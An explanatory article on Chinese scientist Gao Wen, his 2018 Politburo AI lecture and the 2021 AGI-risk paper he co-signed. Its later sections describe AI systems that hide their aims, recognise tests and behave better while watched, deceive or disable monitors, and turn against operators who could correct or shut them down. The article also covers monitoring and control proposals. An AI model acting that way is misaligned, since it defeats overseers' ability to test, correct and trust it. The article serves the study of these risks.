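# Gao Wen's views on AI capability, computing power and risk since his 2018 Politburo lecture

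## Who is Gao Wen, and what do his terms mean?

Gao Wen (高文, born 1956) is a Chinese computer scientist. He directs Pengcheng Laboratory, a state research institute in Shenzhen, and holds a chair at Peking University. On 31 October 2018 he lectured on artificial intelligence (AI) to the Politburo, the two dozen or so officials at the top of the Chinese Communist Party. Since then he has written and spoken about strong AI, the large models behind today's chatbots, the supply of computing power and the dangers of AI. It is hard to establish whether he thinks human-level AI is close, because several of his key words have two meanings in English and much of what circulates under his name is not wholly his own.

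### From video coding to AI policy

Gao made his career in video coding, which compresses video so that networks can carry it, and in computer vision, which extracts information from images. He studied computer science in Harbin, where he earned a doctorate in 1988, and earned a second doctorate at the University of Tokyo in 1991, according to his Peking University curriculum vitae, *GAO Wen*. He then spent short periods at Carnegie Mellon University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He won state prizes for sign-language recognition in 2003 and face recognition in 2005. He also led the work on AVS, China's own standard for coding audio and video. The state broadcaster uses the second version for ultra-high-definition television. His prizes from before 2018 are mostly for standards and working systems rather than theory.

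Gao worked on policy alongside his research. From 1996 to 2001 he sat on, and chaired, the committee that steered intelligent computing in the 863 Program, a state programme for high technology. City University of Macau's *Academician Gao Wen* records that he later helped draft the New Generation AI Development Plan. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued that plan in 2017, the year before Gao's Politburo lecture, with the aim of making the country the world's leading AI power by 2030.

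| Post | Dates | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Professor, Peking University | from 2006 | holds it |
| Member, Chinese Academy of Engineering | from 2011 | holds it |
| Vice president, National Natural Science Foundation of China | 2013–2018 | ended |
| President, China Computer Federation | 2016–2020 | ended |
| Director, Pengcheng Laboratory | from 2018 | holds it |
| Member, New Generation AI Strategic Advisory Committee | from 2018 | unclear |
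| Deputy chief, Advisory Group of the Education Ministry's AI expert group | August 2018 – December 2020 | term over |
| Deputy, 14th National People's Congress | from 2023 | probably holds it |

Gao's academy and laboratory titles are well supported. Sun Zifa (孙自法) and Zheng Yingying (郑莹莹) (2026) used both in *高文院士：中国科研体系应“四路并进”*, a China News Service report of 13 September 2026 on his speech by video link to a forum in Shanghai. The university's curriculum vitae, which includes an award from 2025, lists his professorship as current.

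His advisory seats are harder to date. The government formed the Strategic Advisory Committee in 2018 to help carry out the 2017 plan. Gao was a member when he gave his lecture, but it is unclear whether he still is. The Education Ministry's group had a fixed term. Its job was to advise universities on AI training, research and cooperation with industry, according to a translation of the ministry's notice by CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. In May 2023, China Daily's *Gao Wen* (2023) referred to his membership of the National People's Congress, the national legislature, in the past tense, only two months after the current congress first met. This looks like a mistake, since a ScienceNet headline of March 2025 still called him "Deputy Gao Wen" and the congress sits until early 2028.

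### Pengcheng Laboratory

Pengcheng Laboratory takes its name from a nickname for Shenzhen and began as a provincial project. In December 2017 Guangdong launched its first four provincial laboratories, hoping that national laboratories would grow out of them. The one in Shenzhen was for "cyberspace science and technology" and was led by the Shenzhen campus of Harbin Institute of Technology. Its partners included Tsinghua and Peking universities, Huawei, ZTE, Tencent and state-owned aerospace and electronics groups, according to Guangzhou Daily (广州日报, 2017). The newspaper also reported that the provincial governor told the cities concerned at the launch to secure the funds for building the laboratories. MERICS, a German think tank that studies China, dates the founding to 2018 in its commentary *Peng Cheng Lab (鹏城实验室)* and names the Guangdong and Shenzhen governments as founders. It says around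 410 of the laboratory's scientists work in disciplines designated as frontier and strategic. In March 2024 a laboratory official recruiting in Macau spoke of a research team of more than 1,000 and called the place Pengcheng National Laboratory, according to City University of Macau's *University Anniversary Series Activities*.

Much of its work is for the state. In a 2021 notice for a joint doctoral programme with the Southern University of Science and Technology, Pengcheng Laboratory (鹏城实验室, 2021) described itself as a base for the country's "strategic science force" in network information, and the programme's 30 students were to write their theses as part of national research tasks. The laboratory also developed the second of its Cloud Brain supercomputers with Huawei, as Shenzhen Daily's *Cloud Brain II to start computing test* (2020) reported, and trained a large language model with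 Baidu in 2021.

Pengcheng Laboratory also has military ties. CSET's *Downrange*, a survey of Chinese cyber ranges (simulated networks on which people practise attack and defence), lists the National University of Defense Technology among the laboratory's partners. MERICS reports that the People's Liberation Army is believed to rehearse offensive operations on the laboratory's own range. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put the laboratory on its Entity List, which restricts the sale of American technology to the organisations named there. The rule, Federal Register's *Revisions to the Entity List* (2025), covers Pengcheng and six other bodies. In it, the department accuses the seven collectively of seeking American goods to support China's military modernisation and mentions hypersonic weapons, but does not attribute any specific activity to Pengcheng. Even on a cautious reading,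 Gao runs an institution with a large stake in the policies he discusses. He argues for more computing power while directing a laboratory that builds supercomputers, and he discusses risk as part of the system that would have to manage it.

### Weak AI, strong AI and AGI

Weak AI (弱人工智能), also called narrow AI in English, performs particular tasks, such as recognising a face or translating a page. Strong AI (强人工智能) is Gao's term for what comes after it. The English phrase goes back to the philosopher John Searle, who used it in 1980 for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer would literally have a mind. The Chinese term keeps some of that meaning. Gao co-signed a 2021 paper that equates strong AI with artificial general intelligence (AGI) and associates it with consciousness. A machine might do most desk work without anyone having shown that it is conscious, so a scientist who predicts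 that strong AI is remote may be making a claim only about minds, not about abilities.

AGI usually means one system that can handle many kinds of intelligent task, often judged against human performance. The Chinese term is 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*). *Rengong zhineng* means "artificial intelligence", and *tongyong* means "general" but also "for general use", as in a tool that fits many jobs.

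The invented sentence 大模型推动了通用人工智能的发展 can correctly be translated in two ways. "Large models have advanced the development of AGI" makes the speaker seem to believe that chatbots are a step towards a machine with a human range of abilities. "Large models have advanced the development of general-purpose AI" commits the speaker to little more than the claim that a single program can now do many jobs, which hardly anyone disputes. If the speaker advises a government, an English reader of the first version may conclude that the government is pursuing AGI.

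Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *China's Advanced AI Research*, reviewed hundreds of Chinese documents and concluded that the Chinese term generally refers to a search for more broadly capable AI, whether below, at or above human intelligence. They argue that because the adjective comes before "artificial intelligence" as a whole, the phrase doesn't imply a copy of human "general intelligence". They therefore prefer "general AI" and would like to drop "AGI". This is a sensible default for 2022, but some Chinese speakers do mean AGI in the full sense, and "general AI" can make them sound vaguer than they are.

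The context often shows whether 通用人工智能 means AGI or, more modestly, general-purpose AI. Zhang Chenhao (张晨昊, 2026), in *高熙：人工智能的竞赛中，真正的对手是时间*, reports a speech by an engineer at the AI company DeepSeek and prints "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese term. The engineer expects it within his generation, so he clearly means AGI. *大模型及其发展趋势*, a text on trends in large models from Tsinghua University's institute AIR, puts "genuine" 通用人工智能 ten or even twenty years away. The text discusses ChatGPT, so general-purpose AI in the modest sense already existed when it appeared, and the term must mean AGI.

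Elsewhere, *tongyong* has nothing to do with AGI. Wan Zhe (万喆, 2026), in *以人工智能合作共促亚太发展繁荣*, calls AI a 通用目的技术, the standard Chinese for "general-purpose technology". Economists use that label for inventions like the steam engine that spread through the whole economy. Gao's essay of 24 February 2025 in *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, uses a similar term. In the text that the website Laoyaoba reprinted without a byline, the essay describes AI as having the typical features of a 通用技术, a general technology. This refers to the economic reach of AI as it exists now, so it isn't evidence of Gao's views on AGI.

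### Safety and security

The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) covers both safety, which is protection against accidents, and security, which is protection against attack. According to the official report of the 2018 Politburo session, Xi Jinping, the party's general secretary, asked that AI be *anquan*, reliable and controllable. *Translation* (2018), from DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, renders the word as "secure". "Safe" would have been just as correct, and would have led English readers to think more about accidents and less about attacks.

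Gao's bilingual slides for a United Nations event series show how he or his staff translate *anquan*. *The Open-Source Ecosystem and Data-Sharing Security System* (Gao 2020) uses "security" for *anquan* in its title, but a line further down translates the *anquan* of data as "data protection". The talk is about how to supply enough data for training large models while keeping that data protected. A talk like this is not about AI safety in the sense now common in English, where the worry is that a capable system may act against the wishes of the people who run it.

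But the same word does cover that worry. Fang Binxing, the engineer behind China's internet censorship system and, according to MERICS, Pengcheng's cyber range, used both senses in a November 2026 lecture. According to Guangming Online's *如何给智能体划边界？* (光明网, 2026), he first discussed AI as a tool for attacking and defending networks. He then turned to what he calls "derived" *anquan*, where an AI agent has no technical defect but does things that nobody authorised or wanted. He added that the agent needn't be conscious for this to happen. If it plans for itself and gives its goal more weight than its constraints, he said, it will treat human intervention as an obstacle. An English translation would have to switch from "security" to "safety" halfway through, or readers would miss the second half of the argument. When Gao uses the word, too, only the surrounding sentences show which kind of danger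 he means.

### Ranking the evidence

Gao's signed essays are the best source for his own views, because he alone puts his name to them and he has time to choose his words. Even so, parts of them repeat official language. The 2025 *People's Daily* essay opens by quoting Xi's 2018 speech at the session on the "lead goose" effect of AI, meaning its power to pull other industries along behind it. Soon after, it calls the development of AI an important strategic handhold for gaining the initiative in global technological competition. That sentence also comes from Xi in 2018, almost word for word, but the essay doesn't put it in quotation marks. Such passages are good evidence that Gao keeps to the official line, but not of what he would write unprompted. A definition, a date or a preference for one technical route over another is much better evidence of his own views.

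Interviews and speeches come next. Gao may depart from the script in them, but readers often have only a reporter's account of what he said. Sun and Zheng, for example, paraphrase his four September 2026 proposals for Chinese research without quoting a full sentence. A transcript or his own slides would be more trustworthy.

Co-authored papers rank below both. By putting his name on a paper, Gao showed that he was willing to stand behind the text as a whole, but he may not have written any given sentence, because senior authors in large research groups often do little of the drafting.

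His laboratory's actions are a different kind of evidence. Supercomputers and large models are expensive, so spending on them is a better guide to priorities than any speech. But that spending reflects more than Gao's own priorities, because two governments set up the laboratory and companies such as Huawei have their own interests. It is also impossible to infer a date for AGI from a purchase of chips.

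Readouts, the official news reports of meetings, come last. The October 2018 readout has one sentence about Gao, to the effect that he explained the subject and offered opinions and suggestions. The rest is almost entirely Xi's speech. It is an excellent record of what the leadership wanted the country to hear, but it contains almost nothing of what Gao told them.

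## What did Gao tell the Politburo in October 2018?

The public record does not show what Gao told the Politburo. He lectured behind closed doors on the current state of AI and where it was heading. The lecture was on 31 October 2018, at the Politburo's ninth collective study session since the 2017 party congress. The report by the state news agency Xinhua, translated by DigiChina, has one sentence on his explanation and suggestions. It adds only that the members listened carefully and discussed the subject before Xi spoke.

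Even the sentence about Gao is mostly standard wording. Hart (2021) analyzes the 151 study sessions between 2002 and mid-2021 in *The CCP's Shifting Priorities* and notes that the experts typically "explain" (讲解) the topic and often add "work recommendations" (工作建议). So the word "suggestions" in Xinhua's report doesn't show that Gao pressed the leaders for anything in particular.

Gao does not appear to have published his text, his slides or any recollection of the day. The editor of DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments from 2025, still treated Xinhua's report as the fullest public account of the 2018 session. An anonymous contributor to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, points out that the Politburo doesn't release the slides from these sessions. Lecturers do sometimes talk about the experience afterwards. One of them, named Liu, told China Daily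 (2007) that the leaders sometimes disagreed with one another and their debates could be quite vigorous, but he was describing the general atmosphere of the meetings, a decade before Gao's lecture.

### What Xi said

The timing helps explain the tone of Xi's speech. Study sessions usually take place on the same day as the Politburo's monthly meeting, and that week's meeting dealt with an economy under trade pressure from the United States, according to Gitter, Bowie and Callan (2018) in *Weekly Report 2|4*. Xi spoke mainly about industrial strategy. He used the image of a "lead goose" to argue for giving AI priority. He wanted China to have the "critical and core" technologies firmly in its own hands and told officials to pay attention to the country's weak points. According to the South China Morning Post's *Develop and control*, Zhang Lifan, a commentator in Beijing, took the speech as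 a sign of Xi's belief in self-reliance.

On basic research, Xi asked the state to support scientists who enter the "no man's land" beyond the current frontier of AI, and to aim for disruptive breakthroughs in theories, methods, tools and systems. This passage is the most compatible with a long-range goal such as AGI, but Xi named no such goal. He spent much more time on uses for AI, including manufacturing, medicine, education, elder care, government decision-making and public security. He counted China's huge amounts of data and large market as advantages.

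Near the end, Xi asked officials to analyse and prevent the potential risks of AI, to protect the public and national security, and to ensure that AI is secure, reliable and controllable. He also wanted research on legal, ethical and social problems, followed by laws and ethical rules. Xinhua's report gives no examples of risks, so it is hard to tell what he was worried about.

"Controllable" (可控) is ambiguous. Chinese officials also use the word in the phrase "independent and controllable" (自主可控), which Graham Webster, DigiChina's editor, explains as freedom from problematic foreign dependencies or interference. In Xi's sentence about risk, it more likely means that people can keep AI systems under control, which could apply to anything from a faulty medical program to a machine that resists its operators.

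Neither strong AI nor AGI appears in Xinhua's report, but this is weak evidence that Gao left the subject out or that the leaders had no interest in it. As Helen Toner of CSET observed in the DigiChina forum, the readout of the Politburo's next session on AI, in April 2025, didn't mention large language models either. They were the most prominent AI technology at the time, and the Chinese authorities were already regulating generative AI. Xinhua could also have left out a discussion of AGI in 2018.

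### Whose words were they?

Xi spoke after Gao, so some of his speech might summarize the lecture. In one sentence that sounds like a computer scientist's briefing, Xi listed five forces behind the progress of AI: the mobile internet, big data, supercomputing, sensor networks and neuroscience. He then named five new features, from deep learning to autonomous operation. All ten items appear in the same order in the State Council's New Generation AI Development Plan of July 2017. Gao helped draft that plan, so he may have helped word the sentence more than a year before the session, but Xi's speechwriters could also have copied it from the plan without consulting him.

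The way officials prepare these sessions makes it harder still to separate the lecturer's ideas from the party's. The most detailed account is Lu (2007), in *The Collective Study Sessions of the Politburo*, which covers the first 43 sessions under Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor. In the standard two-hour format, two experts spoke for 40 minutes each, the members had 30 minutes for discussion, and Hu closed with a ten-minute speech. Preparation usually took three months:

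1. The Central Committee's Policy Research Office chose the topic and passed it to a ministry.
2. The ministry put together a team of researchers and picked the lecturers, subject to approval by the party's General Office. Sometimes several teams competed.
3. The team wrote the text. In some cases the lecturers themselves did not do the writing.
4. The General Office and the Policy Research Office checked and approved the final version.
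5. Officials attended two or three full-dress rehearsals and commented even on the lecturers' volume, tone and speed.

Much of this seems to have continued under Xi. The ChinaTalk contributor cites a professor who lectured on historical materialism in 2013 and said the preparation took over three months. The contributor also writes that party functionaries work with the expert to fit the lecture to the leader's priorities. Hart thinks Xi probably gives final approval to the topics. But Xinhua named only one lecturer in 2018, so if the session still lasted two hours, Gao may have spoken for much longer than the 40 minutes each expert had under Hu.

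If Gao's lecture went through this process, party officials had his text well before 31 October. Xi's staff could have used it in writing the speech, and officials could have adjusted the lecture to suit what Xi planned to say, so a similarity between the two would not show who influenced whom. Even a complete transcript would be a text that party offices had approved and Gao's colleagues might have written.

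The discussion after the lecture was probably the least scripted part. Lu mentions a December 2004 session on the history of socialism that lasted more than three hours, including over an hour of discussion. If Gao gave the leaders an unrehearsed opinion about strong AI, he most likely did so in answer to a question, but Xinhua reported none of the questions or answers.

### What the sessions are for

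Each session offers two hours of expert advice but takes three months to prepare, which suggests that it mainly serves other purposes. Lu points out that China's leaders can talk to an expert privately whenever they like. The sessions inform the leaders, but they also show lower officials what the leadership cares about, publicise new programmes, help the leaders agree on a course and present them to the public as people who study. They can also bring a scholar to the leaders' notice. Wan Gang, a university president who lectured on science strategy in 2004, was running the science ministry by 2007. Staff of the General Office told Chinese reporters that the sessions improved how officials carried out decisions far more than they improved the decisions themselves.

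The 2018 session fits this description well. The government had adopted its AI plan fifteen months earlier and needed ministries and provinces to act on it. According to the South China Morning Post, Xi had never before gathered the Politburo to study AI. The ChinaTalk contributor presumes that the session served to clarify how officials should interpret and carry out the plan. Gao was a natural choice to explain it because he had helped draft it and sat on the committee advising on its implementation. He may have added his own criticisms or warnings, but the organisers had little reason to invite a lecture that questioned the plan.

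### Gao's other statements from the period

His public talks and interviews would be a better guide, but those from 2017 to 2019 are hard to find. Although he must have spoken in public often as president of the China Computer Federation, no known talk or interview from those years sets out his own view of strong AI or of China's strengths and weaknesses in the field.

The closest substitute is a joint paper from the spring before the lecture. *人工智能的回顾与展望* ("AI: review and outlook"; Wu Fei (吴飞) et al., 2018) examines the problems facing AI in China and recommends research for the National Natural Science Foundation to fund over the next five years. Gao is the seventh of its sixteen authors and was a vice president of the foundation until that year. Another author, Zheng Nanning, gave the Politburo's AI lecture in 2025. The paper came out of a forum that the foundation organised, and its three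 subjects are brain-inspired computing, the basic science of AI and the automation of process industries such as steel and chemicals.

Neither "strong AI" nor "AGI" appears in the paper's abstract or keywords. By signing it, Gao showed that he was content to support a programme of basic research combined with industrial use, which is roughly what Xi asked for in October. The paper has sixteen authors, three of them from the foundation, so it is weak evidence of Gao's personal views beyond that support.

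The evidence about his views on risk has a similar problem. The ChinaTalk contributor describes both of the Politburo's AI lecturers as vocal about potential risks, and in Gao's case cites the paper on AGI that he co-signed in 2021. He may well have held the same opinions in 2018, but a paper from 2021 can't show that he mentioned them to the Politburo.

### Tan Tieniu's lecture to the legislature

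Officials heard another lecture on AI at almost the same time, and its text is public. Tan Tieniu spoke to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which handles the legislature's work between its annual meetings. CCAS's *China-Internal* dates the lecture to about 26 October. Tan was deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and, like Gao, a specialist in computer vision. DigiChina published a translation as *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (2018).

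Tan divided AI into specialised AI, which he also called weak AI, and general AI (the translators' term for AGI), which he also called strong AI. His standard for general AI was the human brain's ability to see, hear, reason, learn, plan and apply what it learns in one case to another. It did not include consciousness. He said machines could already beat people on specialised tasks, as they had at the board game Go, but general AI was "still in its starting phase". Existing systems were very weak at abstraction and reasoning, he added, and general intelligence in real environments would require medium- and long-term work on theory and technology.

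Gao called the move from specialised to general AI an inevitable trend but gave no date for it. He told the legislators that the US government, DeepMind and Microsoft were all working towards general AI. He complained that many people expected it far too soon, and he listed as a misconception the belief that robots would rule the world within 30 years.

Tan said that China published more AI papers than any other country but ranked only 34th by a measure of how often other researchers cite them. Several of his comparisons with the United States were unflattering to China.

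| Tan's figures | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies (2018) | 2,039 | 1,040 |
| High-quality papers on frontier AI topics | 1,325 | 248 |
| Authors of journal papers on those topics | 4,804 | 2,267 |
| AI professionals (early 2017) | over 850,000 | over 50,000 |

These numbers come from different sources and depend heavily on definitions. The count of professionals, for example, is from LinkedIn, which far fewer people used in China than in America. Overall, Tan said that China did well in applications such as face recognition but badly in the underlying theory, chips and software. No Chinese company made the top ten in a ranking of more than 100 AI chip firms. He treated the recent American ban on sales to the telecoms company ZTE as a warning against relying on imported chips and basic software. He also told the legislators that local governments and investors had rushed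 into AI unrealistically and that there was a danger of a bubble.

Tan's concerns about risk were mostly legal and social, including privacy, discrimination, responsibility for driverless cars and the ownership of works that AI creates. He said that China was behind in regulating AI and managing its risks, and he recommended new legislation and an open system of supervision. He may have emphasized these points more than he would have before the Politburo because he was speaking to a legislature.

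Tan's lecture shows that, in the same week, a senior scientist could tell high officials that China was well behind the United States and that general AI was a long way off. Gao could presumably have spoken as frankly. He probably also discussed basic research and control over core technologies, since Tan and Xi both stressed them and they were central to the policy Gao was there to explain. There is no similar reason to think he shared Tan's view of general AI, since Xi's speech contains nothing like it. Computer scientists disagreed in 2018 about how far off general AI was, and we don't have Gao's own answer from that year.

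## What does the 2021 paper on the risks of AGI argue?

Two and a half years after his Politburo lecture, Gao co-authored a seven-page paper on how people might lose control of AGI. Liu Yuqing (刘宇擎), Zhang Yuhuai (张玉槐) and colleagues argue in *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2021) that an AI able to redesign itself could outgrow human control, and that researchers should prepare safeguards before anyone builds one. The paper came out on 1 June 2021 in *Strategic Study of CAE*, a journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering (CAE), with Gao listed last of seven authors. Much of its reasoning comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

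### A definition with consciousness in it

The Chinese original, *针对强人工智能安全风险的技术应对策略*, calls its subject 强人工智能 (strong AI) and adds "AGI" in brackets. The term therefore can't merely mean a general-purpose tool, which is the usual doubt with Chinese texts on the subject.

The 2021 paper defines AGI partly by what it can do. Narrow AI needs a separate system for each kind of intelligent behaviour, while AGI can handle many kinds. According to the paper, nobody can reach AGI just by improving narrow algorithms. The paper also says that, from the standpoint of cognitive theory, AGI has consciousness, values and a view of the world, and may even have something like biological instincts. It might share human morals, or reason in its own way and become a "machine with a soul".

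Since 2021, AI has come closer to meeting the ability half of this definition. A single large model can now write software, translate and answer medical questions, so on ability alone AGI looks close or partly achieved. But the definition also requires consciousness, and there is no accepted test for that in a machine.

The authors expect AGI to come from imitating the brain. They think researchers might, within 20 years, analyse human and animal brains in far more detail than today's artificial neural networks reflect, and design new networks from the results. These networks would run on a "neurocomputer", whose artificial neurons would exchange brief pulses, called spikes, much as biological neurons do. For this, they cite a 2019 review of brain-like machines that two of them, Huang Tiejun and Yu Zhaofei, wrote with a colleague.

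The 20-year estimate, which points to about 2041, is a guess about when brain research will be detailed enough to copy the brain, not a forecast for AGI. The authors say only that the neurocomputer "could" then become a platform for AGI. Developers built today's large models by training ordinary neural networks on enormous amounts of text, without a detailed map of the brain, so the estimate is little help in predicting when AI will match human abilities.

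The 2021 paper lists four opinions on how far away AGI is, without choosing between them. It names the scientists who hold them only in the references.

| Scientist | Opinion as the authors summarise it | Original |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang Bo | Current methods are flawed and AI must learn to comprehend. True AI is still very far off. | 2018 |
| Xu Zongben | Autonomous intelligence will take several decades. The basic problems are mathematical. | 2020 |
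| Zhou Zhihua | Progress has come from narrow AI. Mainstream researchers don't aim for AGI and advise against pursuing it. | 2018 |
| Huang Tiejun | Humanity can't be satisfied with weak AI, and the evolution of intelligence can't be halted. Consciousness remains to be explained. | 2018 |

Only Zhang and Xu discuss how far away AGI is. Zhou and Huang disagree about whether scientists should pursue it. They published their pieces in successive issues of the China Computer Federation's magazine in early 2018, when Gao was the federation's president, so he probably knew of the dispute before he lectured to the Politburo. All four gave their opinions before ChatGPT was released.

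The 2021 paper concludes only that AGI research brings both risks and opportunities and therefore needs safeguards and codes of conduct. This conclusion doesn't depend on whether AGI is ten or fifty years away. The paper also criticises Chinese universities and companies for paying more attention to developing AI than to the safety of AGI, and says that China is behind the international frontier in this research.

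### Where the danger comes from

The authors trace the danger to models that people can't interpret, algorithms and hardware that fail, and a consciousness that people can't control.

To show the problem with uninterpretable models, they imagine a medical system running on a neurocomputer. Doctors can measure how often its diagnoses are right, but if they don't know which factors it considered, they can't rule out that something irrelevant, such as noise in the spikes, affected a particular diagnosis. For the same reason, they can't confirm that the system is working towards the objective its designers gave it.

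The paper's examples of unreliability come from older machines. A European rocket, evidently the Ariane 5 of 1996, failed because its software produced a number too large for the hardware to hold. In the Wall Street flash crash, a computer system relied on an assumption that was no longer true, and the resulting share price errors cost over a trillion dollars. The paper also predicts that hackers will attack AGI once many people use it. Other software faces these risks too, although a failure would matter more in a system that does more.

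Uncontrollable consciousness is a risk only with AGI, and the authors discuss recursive self-improvement in connection with it. Designers build a first version, which they can control well, and give it rules for developing further. But the system might then write better rules than people could, and each improvement would make it better at finding the next, until it was far beyond human understanding.

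If, for example, the first redesign took a year and each later one took half as long as the one before, the total would be 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years, which never exceeds two years however many redesigns there are. If each improvement were instead harder to find than the last, the redesigns might keep taking a year each, and people would have time to react. The authors assume something like the fast case without arguing for it, and even describe the computing abilities of AGI as theoretically limitless. It is odd that Gao put his name to that description, since redesigning an AI takes chips, electricity and experiments, and he runs a laboratory that builds supercomputers because computing power is scarce.

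A 2026 essay in the newsletter Logogram, *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, compares these sources of danger with an earlier Western list of problems: assurance, robustness and specification. Assurance means being able to check what a system is doing, and robustness means withstanding errors and attacks. These match the paper's first two sources well. Specification, which means giving a system the right goals, matches the third less well, because a machine can have the wrong goals without being conscious.

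### Capability, motivation and behaviour

The paper offers questions and arguments about the risks under the headings of capability, motivation and behaviour. The abstract describes this as a system for assessing the risks, but it has no tests, scores or thresholds, so a regulator couldn't use it to decide whether a particular AI system was dangerous.

To describe AI capability, the authors borrow an image from the roboticist Hans Moravec, as presented in Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. Human skills form a landscape in which higher ground represents tasks that are harder for computers, and a rising sea covers the tasks they can already do. The critical point comes when the water reaches the design of AI itself and computers replace people in AI research. After that, the authors say, nobody can permanently guarantee that the new algorithms are reliable. This critical point is the most practical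 idea in the assessment, because people can observe how much AI research is done by computers.

Under motivation, several of the questions are about human motives, such as how to avoid an arms race in AI weapons or stop higher productivity from increasing inequality. The authors then turn to the machine's own motives and to what Bostrom calls the "treacherous turn". A weak AI cooperates because its operators could otherwise correct it or switch it off. Once it can resist them, it no longer has that reason to cooperate and may turn against them. The authors see no need to worry while AI is weak and under control, but they write that when it surpasses people in every ability and has consciousness, it becomes hard to judge whether it will keep obeying.

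To analyse AGI's behaviour, the authors use the economists' "principal–agent" problem, in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) who may have different interests. Employers handle this partly by watching how a new employee behaves. The authors doubt that this works for AGI, because an AGI could choose a different strategy for each situation. Good behaviour in early tests would then give people no rational basis for trusting it later.

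Suppose that a safe system and a system with hidden aims both pass every test, the second because it can tell when people are testing it. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a system is safe after it passes a test are the prior odds multiplied by the chance that a safe system passes divided by the chance that an unsafe one does. Here that ratio is 1, so no number of passes changes the odds. If unsafe systems sometimes fail, the ratio is above 1 and each pass is some evidence that the system is safe.

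Later research supports the 2021 paper on this point, with a qualification. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that leading models sometimes recognised that they were being tested, and took fewer covert actions when they did. A test can therefore make a model look safer than it is. But the researchers still caught many covert actions, and they noticed the effect of testing partly because the models wrote out their reasoning. Present systems are poor enough at concealment for tests to be worth running, but the 2021 argument is about systems that are better at it.

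### The proposed remedies

The 2021 paper divides its remedies between the research stage and the stage when AGI is in use. For researchers, it puts interpretability first. It recommends modelling AGI on the structure of the brain, working out the mathematics of deep learning and developing meta-learning, which trains a system how to learn so that it needn't start from scratch with each new task.

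They believe that meta-learning would also make models easier to interpret. The Logogram essay's author doubts this, because a general mechanism for learning could be more abstract than the separate skills it produces, and so harder to understand. According to the essay, current technology is also very far from interpreting any significant mechanism inside a deep learning system. If that is right, the first remedy on the 2021 paper's list is still mostly an aim. Copying the brain seems no more promising for making AGI transparent, because the brain is also hard to interpret.

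The paper then proposes explicit rules on what an AGI may do. In its proposed design, a "value network" holds the system's values and guides an "action network", which acts. The paper acknowledges that limiting the reasoning inside the value network would be extremely difficult. It therefore proposes adding rules by hand to the action network and checking each action separately, whatever the reasoning behind it.

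To enforce this, the paper proposes using trusted computing, a family of techniques for defending computers against malicious code, which it compares to an immune system. A monitor would track the AGI's actions over time and check whether they fit acceptable values. If they didn't, a mechanism outside the AGI would interrupt it.

This doesn't contradict their warning that early behaviour can't establish later reliability, because a monitor only has to recognise a harmful action in time to stop it, not predict it. The difficulties are that the harm must be recognisable and that the AGI must be unable to deceive or disable the monitor. The authors don't explain how a monitor would keep up with a system that surpasses human understanding, or what bad values would look like in a record of actions.

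The general idea has held up, though. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe a similar combination at Google DeepMind. They want training methods that give a model the right aims, and monitoring and access controls that limit the damage if the training fails. The Logogram essay compares the 2021 proposals to "AI control", research on how to use AI systems safely without trusting them.

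The section on standards is less relevant to safety than it sounds. It calls for standard model components, training methods, datasets and security guarantees. Much of the argument for standard components and training methods is that they would let hardware run models faster and make it easier to move models between systems. The paper says security standards should be clear and executable, but it doesn't suggest any.

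For AGI in use, they begin with familiar dangers, such as deepfakes, flaws in driverless cars and remote medicine, and faulty or malicious components from other suppliers. They then discuss how to choose an AGI's motives in advance, and set out four approaches:

- *Direct specification* gives the system explicit rules or goals. The authors find this unpromising. A rule against harming humans needs a definition of "harm" and of "human", and a system told to make people smile could stimulate their facial muscles.
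- *Domesticity* gives it modest ambitions, so that it keeps its own activity within set limits.
- *Augmentation* starts with a system whose motives are already acceptable and makes it more intelligent. Its motives may not survive the change.
- *Indirect normativity* specifies a process for working out the right standards and leaves the AI to carry it out.

A related proposal is "value loading", or giving an AGI human values. Nobody can list the right action for every situation, so the values have to take a more abstract form, such as rules or formulas. The authors call evolutionary algorithms a feasible way to do this. A program would produce rules at random, score them and keep the best. They also suggest reinforcement learning, in which a system picks up values as it seeks rewards. But they add that human values evolved over millions of years to suit the human brain. They say only whole-brain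 emulation, a working computer copy of a brain, could reproduce that process.

The Logogram essay's author finds this passage incoherent, with some reason. A program can score candidate rules for how well they match human values only if someone has already specified those values. AI companies have since found a partial answer without emulating any brains. They have people compare a model's answers, then train the model towards the preferred ones. This works well enough to make chatbots useful, but a model can learn to give answers people prefer without sharing their values, which is the problem the authors raised about behaviour.

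They also ask countries to cooperate on AGI and share their research, citing a 2018 declaration by 25 European countries as an example China could learn from. Finally, they want China to train more specialists of its own.

### The conclusion, and Bostrom's share in it

In their introduction, the authors say it is unknown whether an AGI's decisions would affect human survival. They make a much stronger claim in the conclusion, that if AI reaches a certain level and an intelligence explosion (a very rapid run of recursive self-improvement) follows, the default result "will inevitably be catastrophic". They want humanity to watch for the danger, look for countermeasures and design a controlled intelligence explosion, with the right starting conditions and acceptable results, but they don't ask anyone to stop AGI research.

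Nothing in between justifies "inevitably". The argument establishes at most that people might be unable to tell whether an AGI was safe.

The 2021 paper closely follows Bostrom's book. It credits him with the treacherous turn, the four approaches to motivation and the three steps of brain emulation (scanning, translation and simulation). The principal–agent comparison, the forced smile and the point about listing every situation also appear in his book, but the paper doesn't credit him for them. Its conclusion is close to his chapter on control, which begins by supposing that catastrophe is the default outcome of an intelligence explosion. He then asks whether a "controlled detonation" is possible, with initial conditions that lead to a desired or at least acceptable result.

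But the paper leaves out the two ideas on which Bostrom bases his pessimism. One is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent machine need not be kind. The other is that many different goals give a machine the same reasons to avoid being switched off and to gather resources. Without these ideas, the paper describes a catastrophe but doesn't explain why it should be the default outcome. The paper is also more hopeful than Bostrom about using evolutionary selection to load values. He considers it unpromising because a powerful search may find something that meets the formal criteria but isn't what people wanted.

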